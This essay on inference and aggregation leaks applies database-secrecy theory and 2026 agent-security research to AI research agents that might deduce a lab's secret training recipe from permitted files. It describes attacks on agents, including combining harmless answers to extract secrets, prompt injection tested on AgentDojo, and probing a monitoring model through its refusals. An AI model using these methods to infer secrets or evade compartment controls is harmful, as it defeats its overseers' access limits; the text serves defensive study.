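Suppose that people's exact heights are secret, but a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about her height, but if the published Lithuanian average is 66 inches, that person can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall.

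Gross doesn't have to be in the database for this to work, so deleting her record would not protect her. Adding noise helps very little, because an average that is off by a tenth of an inch still gives her height to within a tenth of an inch. The owner could protect her only by withholding the average, which the database was built to publish.

### The premises of the proof

Dwork and Naor generalize the example. Their proof needs four premises about the database:

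- It is useful. Users learn the answers to questions they could not have answered before. The proof treats these answers as a string of ones and zeros, w. A database that returns nothing, or only random noise, meets Dalenius's goal but is no use to anyone.
- Its answers are hard to guess. If the secret is ℓ bits long, even the likeliest version of w has a probability of at most 2^−(3ℓ + Υ), where Υ is a safety margin. For a four-bit secret and no margin, that is one in 4,096.
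- It nearly always contains a secret of that length. The probability that it does not is at most γ.
- It protects the secret from users without outside knowledge. Such a user finds the secret with a probability of at most μ.

The proof then adds an informant who knows the database and may give the user one hint. The informant uses a standard mathematical procedure to turn w into a string of ℓ bits that looks random, then encrypts the secret by flipping each bit where the string has a 1. The encrypted secret is the hint. If the secret is 1011 and the string is 0110, the hint is 1101.

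A user with access to the database learns w, produces the same string, and flips the same bits back to recover 1011. Someone who has the hint but not the database cannot tell which string the informant used. Every four-bit secret fits the hint equally well, so the hint alone reveals almost nothing.

Access therefore raises the user's chance of success by at least

1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ)

where ε measures how far the string is from perfectly random. With a 20-bit secret, γ and μ at 0.01 and ε at 0.001, the increase is about 98 percentage points.

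Adding noise to the answers does not make the goal achievable. The informant can include an error-correcting code, extra digits that let the user correct a limited number of wrong answers and recover the right string. This requires the answers to be more uncertain to the user, since the extra digits reveal some information about them. Limits on computing power do not help either. If the informant can find the secret efficiently, he and the user need to do little more than ask the database ordinary questions.

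Encryption can meet a goal much like Dalenius's because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not. A key can't separate the two in a database, because the intended reader is also the person who may misuse the information.

Dwork and Naor admit that their adversary is "arguably contrived". The informant already knows the secret and could just reveal it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all possible outside knowledge, but it does not show that ordinary users have the knowledge they would need to infer a secret. The remark about Gross is more worrying because it could come from someone who knows neither her height nor the average.

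In the laboratory, the contrived version would be a note that one of ALPINE's settings equals the batch number on the third line of SUMMIT's data schedule. The schedule has nothing to do with ALPINE, so no review of SUMMIT's files would flag it. A more natural version would be a published paper that measures how much each of 50 known techniques saves on various mixtures of training data. The paper does not mention ALPINE, and ALPINE's summary does not name a technique, but an agent with both can look for a technique that matches the summary.

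Dwork and Naor recommend differential privacy instead. Its guarantee holds whatever the user knows, but it would not hide ALPINE's method.

### How little perfect secrecy allows

*A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange* (Miklau and Suciu, 2004) studies ordinary tables instead of statistics. It examines when an owner can publish some of a table's rows or columns, called a view, without revealing anything about the rest. It cites a leak from Massachusetts, where a state agency published medical records without names. The voter list for Governor William Weld's home city gave each voter's name, postal code, birth date and sex, and the medical records included the last three. Weld was the only voter with his combination of the three, so the researcher Latanya Sweeney could identify his records.

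Their standard comes from Claude Shannon's definition of a perfect cipher. Let S be the answer to a secret question and V the published views. S is secure if, for every possible answer s and every possible content v,

P[S = s] = P[S = s | V = v]

In other words, seeing the views leaves every probability where it was. They apply this to a table of employees' names, departments and phone numbers:

| Published | Secret | Disclosure |
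|---|---|---|
| Names with departments | The list of departments | Total |
| Names with departments, and departments with phone numbers | Names with phone numbers | Partial |
| Names | Phone numbers | Minute |
| Names of staff in Admin | Names of staff in Shipping | None |

In the partial case, if four people work in each department, a user has a 25 percent chance of guessing anyone's number. In the minute case, a user can tell roughly how large the table is from the list of names, and so learns a little about how many phone numbers there are.

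Miklau and Suciu found a simple test for this standard. A possible row is *critical* to a question if deleting it from some version of the table changes the answer. The secret is secure under every assignment of probabilities to the rows if and only if no row is critical to both the secret and a view. The last case passes because no row is about both Admin and Shipping. A total fails if it includes any row the secret depends on, so every total on ALPINE's dashboard fails.

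Views that pass this test separately are also safe together, even if users pool them. The earlier example of a coin toss and its match with a secret, which are harmless apart but revealing together, doesn't contradict this, because the match fails the test. The match is harmless alone only if the coin is exactly fair. If the coin is biased, the match by itself reveals something about the secret.

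Outside knowledge rules out most of what the test allows. If users know that each employee works in only one department, finding Ruiz in Admin tells them that he is not in Shipping, so the last case fails too. If they know that the table has exactly, at least or at most a certain number of rows, no view is perfectly secure for any secret, apart from trivial ones whose answer is always the same. In a table with exactly 100 rows, for example, every name in Admin leaves one fewer row for Shipping. Users often know roughly how large a table is. Miklau and Suciu point out that a hospital is likely to have between 100 and 1,000 patients.

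They accept that their standard forbids views that people consider safe in practice, and propose measuring the leak instead. They define it as the largest relative rise in the probability of any secret fact. If a company has 1,000 phone numbers, a guess at one person's number has a 0.1 percent chance of being right. A view that narrows the options to four raises that chance to 25 percent, so the leak is at least (0.25 − 0.001)/0.001, or 249. An owner would want a figure far below 1. To calculate it, the owner has to know how likely the user thought each fact was before seeing the view, which again requires estimating the user's outside knowledge.

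Perfect secrecy would leave SUMMIT with even less than the employee table, because Miklau and Suciu assume that rows are independent, whereas the results of different ALPINE runs were all shaped by the same recipe.

### Modeling part of what users know

Researchers working on multilevel secure (MLS) databases reached a similar conclusion from experience. Ashby and colleagues call a general solution impossible because nobody can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. They list eleven kinds of information that people use to make inferences. Seven are in the database or derived from it, such as table names, stored values and totals. The other four are the unstated meaning of the data, specialist knowledge of the field, common knowledge and common sense. The closed-world assumption leaves out these four, although a real adversary would use them.

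Others tried to model part of this knowledge. Morgenstern's *sphere of influence* is everything a user can infer from a chosen core of facts, given what people in the field know. A program can work forward from the core to see what follows, or backward from a secret to find the open items that point to it. Buczkowski's project at Ford Aerospace got as far as an outline design for a tool that would question people about what they knew and build a network of probabilities connecting open facts to secrets.

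Marks looked for a way to avoid listing outside knowledge. His method checks whether all records in the stored data that share an open property also share a secret one. If every captain in the table earns $84,000, someone might be able to infer salary from rank, perhaps using facts outside the database, so the owner should treat the connection as a risk. If captains earn different amounts, no valid general rule can derive a salary from rank alone.

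The check is cautious, because two properties may go together by coincidence, but it misses conclusions that are only probable or that depend on outside facts. If nine captains in ten earn $84,000, a user can make a good guess at any captain's salary. A user who has heard that Adeyemi is the best-paid captain can find Adeyemi's salary from a list of captains' salaries. The check also works only if the open facts and the secret are stored in one database, and a laboratory has no table that pairs every observation in SUMMIT with a technique in ALPINE.

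### What a model brings from its training

A database designer could anticipate some of what a user knew, such as a fueling crew's knowledge of aircraft or a payroll clerk's knowledge of the pay scale. A language model was trained on text about both, as well as about methods for training language models, and its developers cannot list everything it retained. Specialist knowledge, which Ashby and colleagues treated as one item among eleven, is the main reason for using a research agent.

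The laboratory can keep ALPINE's documents out of the model's training data, but this may not keep out what they imply. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on facts that pointed to a conclusion without stating it. In one test, the training data gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or reasoning step by step. Models trained on individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could describe the function.

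The results were unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns, and a training recipe is far more complicated than a city's location. Still, a laboratory that removed the recipe from its training data but left in hundreds of logs from ALPINE runs would be relying on the model failing to infer the recipe from them.

Later work gives some support to filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked most knowledge of the subject after further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about it. But they could use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt. Filtering would therefore limit the knowledge an agent in SUMMIT starts with, but the agent could still use information in the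 files it opens.

Text can also carry something that a filter cannot recognize. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists picked up the preference, although the lists did not mention owls. This did not happen when the two models had different starting points. The experiment transferred a tendency, so it does not show that a recipe could be transferred the same way. It is still a reason to be careful about training SUMMIT's agents on text written by a model that has learned ALPINE's secrets.

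### Secrets that an experiment can reveal

Adeyemi's salary was set by an administrative decision, so a user with no information about her could not work it out even with unlimited computing power. ALPINE's recipe works because of how neural networks learn, and networks in SUMMIT learn the same way, so an agent can get evidence about the recipe by training a model.

This makes a partial leak more useful. In the earlier example, the colleague who narrowed Adeyemi's salary to three candidates can't narrow it further without another source. An agent with three candidate techniques can test each against ALPINE's summary. Even without the summary, it could see which technique saves the most computing power, and that may be all it needs.

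The finished model is another source of evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into it. If the data team's agent is allowed to examine the weights, it can check its guesses about the recipe against the model without reading anything in ALPINE.

Auditing, labels and added noise are controls on answers that come from the owner's files, so they do not affect these experiments. The laboratory can refuse to give the agent computing power, but it also takes small training runs to test data, and a run that tests a data mixture may look much like one that tests a technique.

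### What a hint does to the price

Knowing the outline of a method doesn't give its settings, however, and the experiments needed to find them cost money. Garvey's weighted abduction scored the difficulty of an inference in points, and for a recipe, a laboratory can estimate part of that difficulty from what the experiments would cost.

Suppose again that ALPINE's recipe combines three of 50 published techniques, which allows 19,600 combinations. Each small training run costs $2,000. The techniques work only together, so an incomplete combination shows no gain. The right combination shows enough gain for the agent to recognize it even with rough settings. On average, the agent tries half the combinations before finding it. It then tunes one setting for each technique. With ten plausible values per setting, there are 1,000 possibilities, and the agent again tries half of them on average.

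| What the agent knows at the start | Combinations left | Average cost of finding the combination | Average cost of tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the list of 50 techniques | 19,600 | $19.6 million | $1.0 million | $20.6 million |
| One of the three techniques | 1,176 | $1.2 million | $1.0 million | $2.2 million |
| Two of the three | 48 | $0.05 million | $1.0 million | $1.05 million |
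| All three | 1 | Nothing | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |

Learning the first technique saves the agent $18.4 million, although it provides only about four of the 14.3 bits the agent needs. Learning the other two saves only another $1.2 million. The settings keep the cost at $1 million or more, so ALPINE still has a reason to protect them after the outline has leaked.

A limit on computing power gives less protection the more the agent already knows. With $500,000 to spend on finding the combination, the agent can make 250 runs. Its chance of success is about 1 percent if it knows only the list, 21 percent if it knows one technique, and 100 percent if it knows two. A budget that looks safe before a hint leaks may therefore be far too large afterwards. The limit also doesn't restrict an outsider who steals the agent's notes and has his own computers.

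The savings from a hint depend heavily on whether the techniques work only together. If each one improves a model on its own, the agent can test all 50 separately for $100,000 and keep the best three. If it can also tune the settings one at a time, that takes another 30 runs and brings the total to $160,000. Knowing one technique in advance would then save a single run, or $2,000. ALPINE could be less strict about such hints, but only because the recipe would be cheap to rediscover without them.

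### When delay is enough

A compartment does not have to keep a recipe secret forever, because ordinary progress makes it less valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given result halved every eight months on average from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a recipe that saves 28 percent of the computing power gives a lead of about 3.8 months, or 115 days. This estimate is rough because it relies on a historical average, and a competitor who combines the recipe with later advances may stay ahead for longer.

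Suppose each small run takes a day and the agent can do 100 at a time. If it starts with only the list, it needs an average of 98 days to find the combination and five more to tune it. The search takes 103 of the 115 days, so the compartment protects most of the lead even though it can't prevent rediscovery. If the agent knows one technique, the whole search takes about 11 days, and ALPINE loses about three months, which is most of the lead the compartment was protecting.

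The search would be slower and more expensive if a technique's benefits appeared only in large models. If each test needed a $1 million run, an agent that knew one technique would still have to spend about $589 million on average to find the other two. Before ALPINE sends a summary to SUMMIT, its staff should therefore ask how small a training run could confirm each hint. If a $2,000 run can confirm the hint in the row on copied files, leaving that row out could matter more than all the procedures for handling the document.

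## Rules based on what an agent has already read

A laboratory cannot list everything an agent has learned elsewhere, but it can record which internal files the agent has opened and use that record to decide which files the agent may open next. Such a rule could have stopped the clerk at the weapons plant after his first lookup. Researchers worked out precise versions of these rules around 1990.

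### The Chinese Wall

The best-known rule of this kind comes from financial firms, where an adviser must not see the confidential files of two competing clients. David Brewer and Michael Nash formalized this practice in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). They group files by company, and companies into *conflict classes* such as banks or oil companies. A user may open a company's file if he has already opened one of that company's files, or has opened no files in that company's conflict class.

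A new analyst may therefore read about any bank. Once she has opened a file on Bank A, she can no longer read about Bank B, but she can still choose an oil company to read about. Brewer and Nash proved that the firm needs at least as many analysts as its largest conflict class has companies, because otherwise nobody could read some of the files.

The rules also restrict writing. Suppose one analyst has read about Bank A and an oil company, and a colleague has read about Bank B and the same oil company. If the first copied Bank A's secrets into the oil company's file, the second could read them there. An analyst may therefore write to a company's file only if she cannot read confidential files about any other company. Ravi Sandhu pointed out in 1992 that this would stop anyone with two clients from writing anything. He applied the rule to each program an analyst runs instead of to the analyst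 herself, so that she could work for each client in a separate window. The firm still had to trust her not to carry secrets between clients in her head.

The rule would suit the earlier case of training run 212, whose schedule and debugging file together reveal the recipe. The laboratory could put these two files in one conflict class. An agent that traces faulty data could open the debugging file but not the schedule, and an agent that plans data deliveries could do the reverse. Neither file would need a higher label, so the data team could keep using both.

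This works only if the two agents never exchange notes. If they do, they count as one user, and once either agent opens one file, neither may open the other file.

The rule does not cover ALPINE's summary. Brewer and Nash let everyone read *sanitized* information, which a firm has disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it describes. The laboratory would treat the summary as sanitized because it names no technique, even though the row on copied files points to one.

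### Labels for whole collections

Catherine Meadows extended the rule to aggregation in multilevel secure (MLS) databases in *Extending the Brewer-Nash Model to a Multilevel Context* (1990). The owner labels collections of files as well as single files, and the system keeps a list of what each user has read. When a user requests another file, the system looks up the label of the collection containing that file and everything the user has already read. It opens the file only if the user's clearance dominates that label.

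Suppose SUMMIT holds three batches of logs from experiments with the recipe, one each on web text, code and mathematics. ALPINE's staff decide that any two batches are safe but all three together reveal too much, so they give the set of three the ALPINE label. An agent cleared only for SUMMIT can then read whichever two batches its task requires, but not the third.

Each file an agent writes carries a list of everything the agent has read so far, and opening the file counts as reading everything on the list. If one agent reads the batches on web text and code and leaves a note, a second agent that has read the mathematics batch cannot open the note, because that would complete the set. Splitting the work between agents therefore does not get around the rule, as long as they communicate only through files that carry these lists. The same tracking would have fixed the army's five-record rule,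 because the system would have counted four records read one day together with four read the next.

Twenty files form more than a million collections, too many to label individually. The owner needs to list only the smallest sensitive collections, because any larger collection that contains one of them needs at least the same protection. But somebody still has to identify those smallest collections. If nobody at ALPINE notices that the schedule and the debugging file together reveal the recipe, that pair has no label of its own, and any agent in SUMMIT may read both.

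### The high-water mark

A simpler rule needs no list of dangerous combinations. Under the *high-water mark*, a reader's label rises to the highest label he has read, and whatever he writes afterwards gets that label too. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the late 1960s, used this method to label new files. With compartments, someone who holds (L₁, C₁) and reads an item labeled (L₂, C₂) moves to

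(max(L₁, L₂), C₁ ∪ C₂)

His secrecy level becomes the higher of the two, and he collects the compartments of both.

Suppose the laboratory keeps the ALPINE label on the summary and clears two agents to read ALPINE material, one in the data team and one in purchasing. The secrecy levels are all equal, so only the compartments change:

| Step | Compartments in the resulting label |
|---|---|
| The data agent opens the schedule | SUMMIT |
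| It reads ALPINE's summary | ALPINE, SUMMIT |
| It writes a list of web sources to buy | ALPINE, SUMMIT |
| The purchasing agent reads the list | ALPINE, SUMMIT |
| It updates the company's supplier budget | ALPINE, SUMMIT |

The finance team can no longer open its own budget, although the budget contains only suppliers and prices. Computer scientists call this *label creep*.

It can happen quickly even if few documents start with the ALPINE label. If one document in twenty has the label and an agent opens documents at random, the agent has a 36 percent chance of avoiding it after 20 documents and a 5 percent chance after 60. Each agent that picks up the label then adds more ALPINE documents to the laboratory's files, so the next agent is more likely to pick it up too.

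Someone has to lower labels by hand to keep the files usable. In RAND's scenario, this happens at the start, when ALPINE approves the summary for SUMMIT. The tags that Dr. Chen's documents carry at ISL4 could help investigators trace a leak, but they do not show how much of the recipe a document reveals.

### Labels on an agent's context

The high-water mark is easier to apply to an agent than to a person because software assembles everything the model reads. This material, called the model's *context*, consists of its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier actions.

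FIDES, a 2025 design by researchers at Microsoft, labels the context with its secrecy and its integrity, meaning how far its sources deserve trust. As described by Girrens and Wang (2026) in *SPA*, FIDES combines the labels of everything the model has seen. Before each action, such as sending an email, it checks the combined labels and those of the action's inputs against the action's requirements, and blocks the action if they don't meet them.

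FIDES has to label the context as a whole because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, a language model mixes all its inputs. In an ordinary program, a tool can often trace which inputs a number depends on, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a sentence a model has written. A sentence about web suppliers therefore gets the ALPINE label if the summary was anywhere in the context.

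Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, keeps most of the data out of the planning model's context. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A separate program then traces the labels through every step and rejects the plan if secret data would go to the wrong place. SPA stores each result with its label. In a later task, the planning model sees only a description of the stored result, such as "invoice from Acme". The program that carries out the plan retrieves the invoice itself, with its original label.

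The main aim is to stop attackers who hide instructions or false data in what an agent reads. SPA reduced their success rate to zero on AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks, and to 0.2 percent on a version with several linked tasks. But the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on the first test and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on the second.

Girrens and Wang attribute this loss mainly to the integrity checks, which reject plans that act on data from untrusted sources. The laboratory might lose less, because ALPINE is mostly concerned with secrecy. But the laboratory would have a different problem, because a researcher usually chooses the next experiment after seeing the last result. SPA's planning model can prepare alternative branches in advance, but it cannot respond to an unexpected result within the same task.

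*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants. FlowSeal raises the label of the agent's working memory when the agent reads a protected record. When necessary, a separate model also compares the agent's proposed output with the protected records before anything leaves the system. This comparison can detect a paraphrase, but in the laboratory the comparing model would need access to the recipe, and an agent could test guesses by seeing which outputs the comparing model refuses.

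### What the labels leave out

For run 212, the schedule and the debugging file both carry the SUMMIT label. An agent that reads only these two keeps that label, because combining SUMMIT with SUMMIT gives SUMMIT. If it then writes down the complete ALPINE recipe, the system labels the note SUMMIT and lets the whole data team read it. Reading the supplier budget requires clearance for both compartments, even though the budget reveals almost nothing.

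A system that combines labels as an agent reads gives a collection the lowest label that dominates the labels of its members. Lin defines a sensitive aggregate as a collection that its owner labels higher than that, so label tracking gives it a label that is too low.

Tracking still stops an agent from copying an ALPINE file into SUMMIT, which is what Bell and LaPadula wanted to prevent. It does not detect what an agent deduces from permitted files, because it follows only where information came from.

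### Agent authorization papers in 2026

Authorization means deciding whether a user or program may take a particular action. Several 2026 papers on authorization for agents identify the gap that label tracking leaves and connect it to the database work.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) uses the term *aggregation inference* for cases where every access in a piece of work is permitted, but the combined result reveals something that no single access would. Tallam traces the problem to statistical databases and classified information, and calls it unsolved in the general case. Agents make it harder because they combine information with a neural network, and nobody has a formal description of what its output will reveal. Agents also find files as they work, so the owner may not know in advance which files will be combined, and the person who receives the result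 may not know which files contributed to it.

Tallam suggests recording the sources of each result for later inspection, restricting which sources an agent may combine, and tracking how each result depends on earlier ones. The second is close to Meadows's rule, although Tallam's review of older access models leaves out the Chinese Wall. For the third, Tallam cites a system called PCAS that raised agents' compliance with written policies from 48 to 93 percent. That figure measures compliance with existing rules, but aggregation inference is hardest to control where nobody has written a rule.

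*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a broader review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, sets out seven requirements for agent authorization and rates how well ten families of security mechanisms meet them. A limit on aggregation was the only requirement that no family met more than partially. Information-flow labels and signed records of an action's history were rated as partially meeting it, and the other eight families as not meeting it. Two of the reviewers assigned the ratings, which apply only to the literature they examined.

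Surapani and colleagues cite the tracker attacks but think the comparison holds only in principle. A tracker works on a fixed database that returns statistics, whereas an agent reasons in ordinary language about the outputs of many tools. The researchers conclude that query auditing and added noise do not transfer directly to an agent's work. That is true of notes and messages, but when an agent queries ALPINE's dashboard, an auditor can check its queries like those of any other database user.

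They list possible remedies, including query budgets, data-flow labels and human approval of sensitive conclusions, but believe a real solution needs a new way of reasoning about whole sequences of actions. Meanwhile, they advise companies to check whether any two permitted tools would together disclose more than a task requires. An agent with 30 tools has 435 such pairs, plus 4,060 sets of three that this check would not cover.

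*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) lists eight weaknesses of agents that query databases. One is the lack of control over what permitted answers reveal in combination, which the paper likens to subtracting one permitted total from another. Another is that many agents reach the database through one shared account, so the database cannot tell who is asking. This would undermine any rule based on history, because the database could keep only one history for all users.

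### An experiment on combined answers

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measured how often one agent could assemble a secret from other agents' harmless answers. It used 119 scenarios built from invented data. In each, several agents hold one table apiece, and no table contains the secret. In one example, the tables match customer numbers to names, customer numbers to purchases, and products to health conditions in insurance claims. An attacker who combines them learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, apparently to check himself for heart trouble.

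The attacker was an agent running on the model Qwen3-32B. The researchers gave it a correct plan of whom to ask and for what, so it did not have to work out how the tables fitted together. The experiment therefore tested whether the other agents would let a good plan succeed. It also included harmless tasks that required combining information in the same way, so a defense could not score well by refusing everything.

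When the defending agents only reasoned step by step about each question, the attacker obtained the secret in 69 percent of scenarios with Qwen3-32B as the defender, 66 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30 percent with GPT-5. The researchers then compared this baseline with five stronger defenses. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of secrets that stayed hidden and the second is the percentage of harmless tasks that succeeded:

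| What the defending agents do | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also know which combination is sensitive | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also see the earlier queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
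| Decide several times and refuse if any vote is to refuse | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Share histories with each other, and refuse if any agent objects | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

The third row is the closest to a history-based database rule. GPT-5 protected 92.1 percent of the secrets in this condition and completed as many harmless tasks as before, while Qwen3-32B did slightly worse than with no extra help. A record of past queries apparently helps little if a model cannot predict what the queries could reveal together. However, the prompt that Patil and colleagues print for this defense contains neither the sensitive combination nor the history, so it is unclear exactly what information the models were given.

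Estimating the questioner's aims protected far more secrets but reduced success on harmless tasks, especially with Gemini. Patil and colleagues prefer the defense in the last row, in which agents share their histories. With Gemini, it had the best average of the two figures, but repeated voting was slightly ahead with Qwen, and the list and history were slightly ahead with GPT-5. With 119 scenarios, one percentage point is roughly one scenario, so these small differences mean little. A stricter score counts a pair of scenarios only if the defense protects the secret and allows the matching harmless task. The best score was 61.8 percent.

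In all the stronger defenses, the researchers had also told the agents which combination was sensitive, so the danger had already been identified, as with Meadows's labels. The experiment does not show whether an agent would notice a dangerous combination that nobody had listed.

### How closely invented customers resemble research

The scenarios are more like the salary example than a training recipe. Customer numbers link the tables exactly, just as rank links names to salaries. A judge can also decide whether the attacker has found the right person and fact. The closest laboratory case is run 212, where a run number links the schedule to the settings. An agent with both files would probably combine them at least as easily as the attacker combined the customer tables.

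ALPINE's summary is different because the agent has to supply the link to a technique from published research and may need experiments to confirm it. The customer scenarios are weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. They may overstate the risk because the attacker had a correct plan and exact links, or understate it because the attacker was a small model by the standards of late 2026 and could not run experiments.

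The defenses would also be harder to apply in the laboratory. In the customer scenarios, the harmless task and the secret are different conclusions, so a careful agent can allow one and refuse the other. In SUMMIT the two overlap, because what the data team needs to know about copied files is also evidence about the recipe. An agent that correctly guessed the data team's honest purpose would still reveal that evidence.

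Tallam cites two studies from less tidy settings. In one, attackers split requests into harmless-looking steps that together broke a company's rules, and succeeded in 71 percent of tests across 14 business scenarios. Only one of the four attack techniques combined details to identify a person, so the 71 percent does not measure aggregation inference alone. In the other study, agents with web search linked anonymous interviews to particular people, although each search was permitted. This is closer to the laboratory's problem because the agents found the connecting facts outside the protected files, but they still inferred a person's identity rather than a method.

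### Secrets that agents simply forward

Agents can also pass on a secret without deducing anything. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios with no malicious agents, in which an agent could legitimately see a protected value but some others on its team could not. Some agents were present only because the team was larger or had a different structure. The value reached such an agent in as many as 52.2 percent of cases, up from 0 in the smallest team, which had no such agents.

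Their remedy checks each recipient before it hides a value. It reduced unauthorized disclosure from 96.7 to 29.25 percent and preserved 94.1 percent of permitted disclosures, whereas hiding every detected value preserved only 20.5 percent. In 95.5 percent of the remaining leaks, the system failed to recognize the protected value in the text. A training technique would probably be harder to recognize than a personal detail, since an agent can describe it in many ways without using its name.

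### Starting a copy that has read nothing

A general who logs in at the unclassified level to write a memo still remembers the secret files he has read. Bell and LaPadula's rules restrict the programs he runs but cannot restrict his memory. Sandhu's analyst likewise remembers what she read in one window when she moves to the next. Database designers had to accept that users remember what they read, but a laboratory can delete an agent's context when a task ends and start a new copy of the same model that has not read the files from that task.

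The older rules are much more practical for agents because a laboratory can start a new copy in seconds. Under the high-water mark, the new copy starts again with the lowest label its work allows. Under the Chinese Wall, one copy can read the schedule and another the debugging file, so the minimum number of analysts becomes a minimum number of copies.

It also allows an arrangement that would be risky with people. Suppose the data team proposes eight mixtures of training data. ALPINE starts a copy that may read both the recipe and the team's figures on supply and price. The copy replies only with the number of the best mixture, and ALPINE then deletes it. A human intermediary would still know both the recipe and the figures. After the copy is deleted, only its answer remains outside ALPINE, and a choice among eight options carries at most three bits. ALPINE would still have to limit the number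 of questions, because the recipe in the earlier example took 14.3 bits to identify, and five such answers could in principle be enough.

The laboratory has to delete more than the conversation. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that shared memory stores collect what many agents have learned, including general conclusions drawn from their work. If a copy saves the lesson "removing copied files halves the savings on code" in such a store, the next copy can read it and so has not started fresh. The laboratory would have to delete the lesson or keep it under ALPINE's label. The same applies to search indexes, saved drafts and files that the agent created.

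Reports have to be kept after the agents are deleted, so they need labels that stay with them from one task to the next, as in SPA. Deleting agents slows label creep in the agents but doesn't lower the labels on documents. A human researcher who reads reports from both compartments still combines their information.

The laboratory must also keep records of the deleted work out of later training data, or new copies could start with the same information as the deleted copy.

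Starting afresh also means each copy must reread the background to its task and cannot draw on what earlier copies discovered, such as which data supplier sends faulty files. The data team could collect such lessons in a handbook, but someone would have to check each entry before new copies read it.

To test the deletion, staff could put an invented codeword in one copy's files, delete the copy, and search the contexts and outputs of later copies for that word. Finding it would show that something survived, but the search would miss a lesson that survived in different words.
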